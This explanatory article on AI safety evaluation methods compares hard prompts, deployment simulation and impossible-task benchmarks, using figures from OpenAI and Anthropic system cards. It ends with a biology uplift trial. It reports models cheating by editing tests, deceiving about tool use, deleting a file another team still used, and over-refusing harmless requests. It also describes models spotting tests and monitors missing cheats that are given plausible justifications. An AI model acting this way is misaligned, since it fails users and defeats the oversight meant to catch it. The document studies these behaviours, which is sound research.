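| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 27.1 → 20.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 59.5 → 47.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 10.8 → 13.3 | 11.4 → 13.7 |
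| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 19.8 → 22.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0% | 12.6 → 10.1 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 3.6 → 2.7 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

In the first four rows, GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.2 on the hard prompts but less often on the representative prompts. Failures in live traffic then rose, as the hard prompts had predicted. Across all nine categories, the hard prompts predicted the right direction of change in seven and the representative prompts in four. Both were wrong about violent wrongdoing. On extremism, the hard prompts showed no change because neither model failed any of them, so the hard test had a ceiling effect there too.

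This doesn't mean representative prompts are a poor guide, because failures on them are so rare that the differences between models are mostly noise. With 100,000 answers from each model, for example, the gap between 55.9 and 46.6 harassment failures would be less than one standard error. The card also labels only the GPT-5.4 column as regenerated, so part of the apparent change may come from the simulation rather than the model.

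The representative prompts were much better for estimating how common each failure would be. OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of 2.5 of the live rates in every category except extremism. The company used these estimates mainly to check for large regressions, and concluded that very significant increases in failures were unlikely. The rate of hateful answers then roughly doubled, though it remained below one in 2,500.

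### Dividing a hard score by ten

The same card contains a fairness test in which OpenAI converts a score on hard prompts into an estimate for ordinary use. A simulated user gives a name more common among men or among women, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates whether the answers to users with male and female names differ in a way that reflects harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because another model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them.

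OpenAI describes these prompts as ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the scores by ten. The published scores are 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2 and 0.0088 for GPT-5.4, where lower is better. Before this division, the scores were about 0.128, 0.100 and 0.088.

Dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking and the ratios unchanged. The resulting scores describe ordinary use only if every model is ten times as biased on the test as in practice. At rates this low, the two-parameter model described earlier implies that the factor is nearly constant, if hard and ordinary prompts distinguish between models equally well. But the prompts target GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses, and a newer model may have lost those weaknesses without improving as much elsewhere. If the right divisor were ten for GPT-5.1 but only five for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4's score would be 0.0176, worse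 than GPT-5.1's.

OpenAI's refusal tests show how much the ratio between failure rates on hard prompts and in live traffic can change. Williams and colleagues report both rates for hate content across four successive models.

| Model | Failures on hard hate prompts | Hateful answers in live traffic, per 100,000 | Hard rate divided by live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | about 1,030 |
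| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |

GPT-5.4 failed the hard prompts half as often as GPT-5, but its rate of hateful answers in live traffic was more than three times as high. Users may have sent more hateful requests in 2026 than in 2025, which could explain some of the increase. If GPT-5.4's live rate had been estimated by dividing its failure rate on the hard prompts by the ratio between the two rates for GPT-5, the estimate would have been about seven times too low. The ratio also differs between categories. For GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the hard prompts was about 60 times the live rate for sexual content and 1,200 times for violence.

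These figures show that researchers need to recheck a divisor for each new model, which requires measuring the same behavior on ordinary traffic. The figures concern refusals, so they do not show that ten is the wrong divisor for the fairness test.

### Forecasting a release by replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues studied whether OpenAI could make such measurements before a release. Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model. The researchers delete everything after each sampled message and have the new model write the next answer. A separate model grades the answer for each kind of misbehavior, and the share that fail is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

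The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their Thinking versions. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

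They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. They publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

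The researchers compared simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts on the nine kinds of disallowed content that both covered, across three model changes, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. In the other 14 cases, where real rates changed less, simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

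OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. In one successful forecast, the simulation predicted that lying about tools would rise from 65 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

Williams and colleagues also used the hard prompts to forecast live failure rates, with a more careful conversion than dividing by ten. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the hard-prompt and live failure rates of three earlier models. This worked badly where a model passed every hard prompt. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on nonviolent wrongdoing, for example, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 answers, compared with 11.4 in live traffic. The simulation predicted 12.0, and it gave the better forecast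 in six of the nine categories.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The difference in the 12 to 7 result comes from just five cases in which simulation predicted the direction correctly and the other method did not. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all five about one time in 16. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures for any model and the study counted the resulting ties as errors. Without extremism, simulation is correct in nine of ten cases and the other method in seven.

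The simulation's score of 12 out of 13 also depends on an improvement made after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. The revised simulation was right about all four, but the representative results printed in the March card were right about only one. With the card's figures, simulation would have been right in 9 of the 13 cases. The revision was legitimate, since the team made it before seeing the outcomes.

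Forecasting that rates would not change worked about as well as simulation. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the results did not support the study's main hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast. Simulation had a better average score than the hard prompts, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat that result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, a correction that made the hard prompts look better.

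Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where real rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Those categories matter most for a release, but choosing them afterward favors simulation, because a no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. This is selection on failure again, applied to forecasts instead of prompts. Simulation did better in only three of the nine categories that changed less, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

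The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had been 11.0 for GPT-5.2, so the simulation predicted a large drop when the rate actually more than tripled.

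To find the source of such errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the users' requests were the same as in live traffic, so any remaining difference had to come from how the simulation ran the model. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the live system perfectly, the biggest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference in the software that generated the answers, which they have since fixed.

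In real traffic, failure rates in the typical category also varied more while a single model was in use than they did between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to instructions and settings. The measured rates also depend on the graders, whose mistakes may not affect the forecast's apparent accuracy if they are the same before and after a release.

Models do not seem to identify simulated conversations as tests, which is an advantage of simulation. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It classified at least 98.9% as tests in each group of conventional tests in the comparison, such as coding benchmarks and tests of scheming. OpenAI's hard prompts probably share some of this advantage, because they also come from real conversations.

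According to OpenAI, the method cannot measure behavior rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. That is not enough protection against a catastrophic failure, which is the main reason to keep tests that concentrate on dangerous situations. Hard prompts can show that a model is capable of a rare failure, though not how often it will happen.

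Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterward. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and 90% of failures fall within the 1% of conversations that a simple filter marks as risky. A test on 100,000 risky conversations would produce about 90 failures, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. The evaluator could then multiply the test's failure rate by 1% to get the contribution of risky conversations to the overall rate, and estimate the rest from a sample of the other 99%. This correction requires knowing how much more likely each risky conversation was to enter the test, which nobody knows for prompts chosen because an earlier model failed them.

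### A version with public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on public data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to share their chats. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

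The forecasts were rougher but still informative. In the main study, they were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. It is an old sample that doesn't represent current use, since most of its conversations are short and few involve tools. Errors were therefore much larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

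Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, adversarial scenarios to test for dangerous behavior such as deception. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

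Here, a large change in the difficulty and style of the prompts hardly affected the ranking. One explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal a general safety trait that also governs behavior in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll's less reassuring explanation is that ordinary failures such as excessive compliance may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. They do not know which is right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, produced almost the same ranking.

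### Anthropic's higher-difficulty sets

Anthropic's tests were also saturated, and it tried to solve this by rewriting prompts instead of collecting failures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes new "higher-difficulty" versions of its tests of harmful and harmless requests. The standard tests used about 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the new ones, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, or 140,000 in all.

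The company made the harmful requests less explicit. In one example, it removed the stated criminal purpose from a request for help recruiting vulnerable teenagers. It made the harmless requests look more suspicious by adding academic framing or elaborate justifications, such as a long story about a medical student preparing a presentation.

The harder tests were in English only, so the table compares them with the English results on the standard tests.

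| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, standard | Safe answers to harmful requests, harder | Harmless requests refused, standard | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

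For harmful requests, the rewriting made almost no difference. The models kept the same order, the gap between the best and the worst stayed at 0.88 points, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the harder set. The larger number of prompts had more effect than the rewriting, because it made a 0.10-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 statistically significant. Anthropic examined the answers and found no meaningful difference in safety.

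Harmless requests gave the opposite result. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused the fewest on the standard test and by far the most on the harder one, while Opus 4.6 went from worst to best. Luck cannot explain a change from 0.04% to 8.50% on 70,000 prompts, and if one ability determined the results, greater difficulty alone would not reverse the order. Anthropic traced the difference to Sonnet 4.5's tendency to treat a detailed justification as a sign of deceit, whereas Opus 4.6 concentrated on the information requested.

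Which model refuses less in practice therefore depends on how people write. If every harmless request resembled either the standard prompts or the rewritten ones, the rates in the table imply that Opus 4.6 would refuse fewer requests than Sonnet 4.5 once the rewritten kind made up more than about 4% of the total. This estimate is rough because the two tests differ in other ways. The standard test includes questions about high-yield explosives, which Opus 4.6 treated with more caution, and Anthropic thinks this helps explain the model's better score on the harder test.

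Differences in content between the tests had a larger effect for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, reports that Mythos Preview gave safe answers to 97.84% of harmful requests on the standard test and 99.14% on the harder one. Anthropic had added a category on illegal and controlled substances to the standard test, which the harder test lacked, and Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the requests in that category. If one category in 15 has a failure rate of 25%, it lowers the average by about 1.7 points, more than the 1.3-point gap between the two scores.

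This model did better on the test that Anthropic had designed to be harder. Designers label a test "higher-difficulty" because they intend it to be harder, but only models' results show how difficult it is. Those results can also change when the designers add or remove a topic, even if they keep every other prompt the same.

### Later system cards

Both companies continued to use targeted tests through 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports single-turn tests of harmful and harmless requests, as well as tests of longer conversations. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats and adversarial behavior.

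OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still includes the hard prompts, with the same warning that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users of its earlier models reported an error, and counts how often a new model repeats that error. If some of the reports concern GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra is compared with, this test puts Sol at a disadvantage.

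The card also applies deployment simulation to coding agents. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models continue each one. Another model imitated the software tools' responses so neither agent could damage real systems. An automated monitor then looked for serious misbehavior, meaning actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

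The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power takes about 30,000 tasks per model by the standard calculation, so the simulation was large enough. A company with enough data can therefore compare two models on a fairly rare behavior without selecting hard cases.

However, some of the apparent improvement could be misbehavior that the monitor missed. The monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

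## Tasks with no honest solution as tests of cheating and deception

Graders can usually recognize a forbidden answer when they read it, but a successful cheat looks like success. When a coding agent's program passes every test, someone has to read the code to find out whether the agent solved the problem or only satisfied the tests. AI researchers call satisfying the tests without solving the problem reward hacking. It is also rare on many ordinary tasks, since an agent that can do the work has little reason to fake it.

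Some evaluators avoid both difficulties by setting tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Any success must then involve cheating, so a computer can count the cases without reading the code, and every task creates a temptation to cheat. The honest response is to stop and explain why the task is impossible.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an early test close to this design. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly and hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs.

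### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds impossible tasks from two existing coding benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench of repairs to real open-source software with many files. Both score programs with unit tests, which run code on a given input and compare the result with the expected output.

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter these tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value. For example, a test might require 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added another that requires a different result for the same input. The benchmark has 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks, each in both versions. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests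 that the code could still pass with the original correct fix or with no fix.

Agents could read and edit the test files, submit up to ten times and see which tests failed. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. The cheating rate is the share of tasks on which an agent passed anyway.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time, or on three problems out of 103. A model's cheating rate on one kind of impossible task does not reliably predict its rate on another. Sonnet 3.7, for instance, had not hacked in any of Palisade's chess games.

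The conflicting tasks show how much the comparison between GPT-5 and o3 depends on the instructions.

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, strict instructions and a way to hand the task to a human | 9% | 12% |
| LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |

With loose instructions on LiveCodeBench, both models cheated on nearly every task, at similar rates. With strict instructions, which told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, their cheating rates differed by 32 points. Neither model's score on the original, solvable problems changed significantly with the wording. The loosest prompt was contradictory because it asked the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. But this does not explain the high cheating rates, because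 they stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the demand to pass.

In the second row, agents can submit a phrase that flags the task for human attention and ends the run. With this option, GPT-5 cheated slightly less often than o3, but with 349 tasks, chance alone could produce the gaps in either of the first two rows. The option's effect on the comparison with Claude Opus 4.1 is more convincing. Without it, Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of these tasks, close to GPT-5's 54%, and the option reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less. An evaluator would therefore conclude that GPT-5 is far more honest than Opus 4.1 only if the test offered the option.

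Feedback had a smaller effect. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the solvable originals from 80% to 83%.

Access to the test files affects some models more than others. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string, which let two contradictory tests both pass. Making the test files read-only worked particularly well against Opus 4.1 but did not stop tricks of this kind. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also somewhat reduced honest performance.

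Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, although they had expected the opposite. They suggest that an agent may need time to understand a complicated codebase even just to fool the tests. More capable models also generally cheated more often. Since the benchmark counts only successful cheats, an agent that tries to cheat and fails scores as if it were honest. The cheating rate therefore reflects skill as well as willingness, and a weak model can look safer than it is.

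### OpenAI's deception tests and real conversations

OpenAI uses similar tasks to test whether a model admits that it could not do something. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI had seen particularly pronounced problems in its earlier reasoning models with blocked coding tasks, unreliable tools and requests with missing information. It tested gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, against o3 in these settings. For example, some coding tasks needed network access that the agent lacked, and some questions about a chart came without the chart.

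The card also reports how often each model was deceptive in ordinary use. An automated monitor read the models' written reasoning in a large set of representative ChatGPT conversations and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. The table compares these rates with the test results. Its fourth row shows how often the models answered questions they should have declined in AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark.

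| Setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 9.7 | 68 |
| Unanswerable questions | 56% | 47% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The newer model did better in all five settings, so the deception tests correctly showed the direction of the change. They overstated the improvement in ordinary use, slightly for coding and by a factor of four for missing images. If all five settings measured a single trait with equal sensitivity, the odds ratio would be the same in each row. It ranges from 1.4 to 68, so no fixed correction could turn one of these test results into an estimate for ordinary conversations.

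The test results and the production rates can nevertheless both be accurate. Suppose that 5.4% of ordinary conversations resembled the broken-tools test, and that both models were deceptive in 1.6% of the rest. Their overall rates would then be 4.8% and 2.1%, matching the monitor's results, even though gpt-5-thinking had improved only when its tools failed. A large improvement on a narrow problem can look modest in ordinary use because most of the remaining deception has other causes.

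The monitor's mistakes add some uncertainty. On OpenAI's set of labeled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive cases. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all responses from each model, the true ratio in ordinary conversations would be about 3.5 instead of 2.3.

Rarity justifies difficult tests less here than it did for hateful or violent answers. By the formula given earlier, detecting the difference between 4.8% and 2.1% takes about 710 conversations per model, compared with 34 blocked coding tasks. A company with millions of conversations can easily use the larger sample if it trusts its monitor. By March 2026 OpenAI was also measuring deception by replaying representative conversations, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card.

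### When the order reverses

Four months after GPT-5's release, the same kinds of test and ordinary traffic gave opposite results about which of two models was more honest. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had previously led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
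| Missing images, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was deceptive about a fifth as often as GPT-5.1 in ordinary traffic. But it did worse than GPT-5.1 on tests with missing images and impossible coding tasks, and almost the same on a test with broken tools. Someone who saw only these three tests would have concluded that the new model was less honest.

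OpenAI attributes part of the missing-image result to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to report that the image is absent. GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format over reporting the problem. Relaxing the format reduced the gap between the models from 54 points to 20, so the format explains much of the gap. The remaining 20 points suggest that GPT-5.2 was also more prone to guessing.

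On some of the coding tasks, the request did not match the software the agent was working on, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing software from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success. If that is right, part of the increase in "coding deception" was not deception.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Other benchmarks leave an honest route open and count how often agents take a shortcut. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted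 a large file that another team was still using. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the reason for testing such mundane work, which is that the same habit could do more damage where more is at stake.

The test separates 20 models well without making the tasks impossible. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences among the best models are less certain. Faisal's interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers nearly the whole range between Astra's rate and Gemini 4 Neon's.

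The rankings can't be compared directly because the models in these results are all newer than the eight in ImpossibleBench. Pairs of models tested on both kinds of task show mixed results. GPT-5 was more honest than o3 in ordinary conversations and on OpenAI's impossible tasks, but cheated at least as often on ImpossibleBench's conflicting SWE-bench tasks unless it could hand them to a human. Cheating and deception are different measures, since an agent that rigs a test and openly admits it has cheated but not deceived. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 swapped ranks even though OpenAI measured deception throughout.

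A company's ranking also varies between tests that are not designed to be impossible. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, meaning actions that were prohibited or outside the task's scope. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. OpenAI's models do better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's test and worse in this one, but the two tests used different models as well as different tasks, so the cause is unclear.

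### The argument over impossible tasks

Impossible tasks are useful mainly because they make cheating easy to score, which matters most for complicated work. Zhong and colleagues used their verified cheats to test AI monitors that read an agent's transcript and judge whether it cheated. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where agents sometimes justified a rigged solution as "backward compatibility". On ordinary software tasks, an evaluator relying on such a monitor could miss half the cheating and would rate models too favorably if they justified their cheating more convincingly.

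Cheating on short problems can be scored cleanly without making the tasks impossible. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in an environment that made cheating easy. They checked for cheating with an AI judge, extra hidden tests and a detector of edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

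Scores on these tasks are also harder to interpret than the design implies. When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests, the few agents that still passed had mostly written solutions general enough to handle unexpected requirements, which is not really cheating. Definitions matter even more when the score depends on judging deception. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that a stricter definition of deception cut GPT-5's rate on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo averages GPT-5's results over 24 environments. If each has equal weight, that change alone lowered the average by 2.3 points, nearly halving it to 2.46%.

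Impossible tasks may also help predict how agents will behave when people assign them harder work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. If so, a model's clean record on ordinary tasks is partly due to how easy they are, and could disappear as users assign harder ones. Some tasks in ordinary use are already impossible, because tools fail and people forget to attach files.

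Critics can reply that these tests put agents under unusual pressure. In one of Apollo's scenarios, an honest measurement would lead regulators to shut down the organization the agent works for. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when its instructions only stated a goal, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. For o3 the rates were 0% and 1%. Under the added pressure, o3's rate was therefore 20 points lower than GPT-5's, even though o3 was about twice as deceptive on average over all 24 environments. However, pressure does not account for all cheating. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, which tested agents on an impossible sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions, found that they often cheated even when the prompt forbade it.

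Training also complicates comparisons. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on partly or entirely infeasible tasks, including blocked coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing content, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. This was sensible, and deception in ordinary conversations fell. But the deception tests used the same kinds of obstacle, and the model improved much more on them than on AbstentionBench. AbstentionBench measures something slightly different, so the contrast does not prove that the training failed to generalize, but it does make the deception tests weaker evidence about how the model would respond to an unfamiliar obstacle.

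Models may also behave better because artificial tasks are easy to recognize as tests, as Williams and colleagues found for conventional evaluations. It is unclear from Apollo's results whether this happened with GPT-5. The model often reasoned about how its work would be graded, but within most environments it was about as deceptive when it recognized a test of its alignment as when it did not.

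A newer design keeps automatic scoring but uses tasks that can be solved honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to an existing benchmark of real coding and command-line tasks, so a program can tell when an agent exploits one. This removes the pressure to cheat that comes from certain failure, but the automatic count covers only the planted loopholes, so an agent that cheats in another way can still be scored as honest.

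## A biology trial and a cyber range: tests too hard to show a difference

The tests described so far were hard enough to show differences between models, and sometimes exaggerated them. A test can also be so hard that nearly everyone scores near the bottom, which hides differences. This floor effect may have occurred in the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a dangerous virus.

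### The novice biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which the researchers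 call the core sequence.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, all participants | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five single tasks, but only the difference in cell culture came close to significance. It became significant when the researchers left out 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions. This result is weak evidence because it is the only positive one among several tasks, each analyzed in two ways. Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

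### What the null result can mean

The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. A statistically significant benefit would have required 13 of its 77 members to finish, compared with the five who finished in the other group.

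Hong and colleagues expected the test to be easier. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 400 people per group when 6.6% of the control group succeeds, but about 140 when 55% does, as in cell culture.

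People with AI access had about 1.8 times the odds of success in cell culture. The same effect on the core sequence would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 11%, or roughly nine people out of 77, which is well within the confidence interval. The trial therefore cannot show whether AI helped less with the core sequence than with cell culture, or helped equally but the test was too hard to reveal it.

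The difficulty was hard to predict. Experts expected a completion rate of 12% and experienced forecasters expected 27%, both too optimistic, while cell culture turned out much easier than anyone had thought. On the second day, the researchers added an easier pipetting standard that let people move on to other tasks, because few were meeting the original one. After the trial, they lowered the threshold for success at virus production. These changes were legitimate because the researchers did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not choose a threshold that favored one side.

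### Credit for partial progress

Partial-credit scoring records how far each person got, not just whether they finished. Some steps will then be suitably difficult for most participants, even if the last one is not. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of the DNA assembly task.

Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these results should not be counted as 21 separate successes for AI. The researchers instead fitted a statistical model to each task to estimate how much AI access raised the odds of reaching a more advanced step. The probability that AI had a positive effect ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. A separate analysis pooled success rates across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with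 a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

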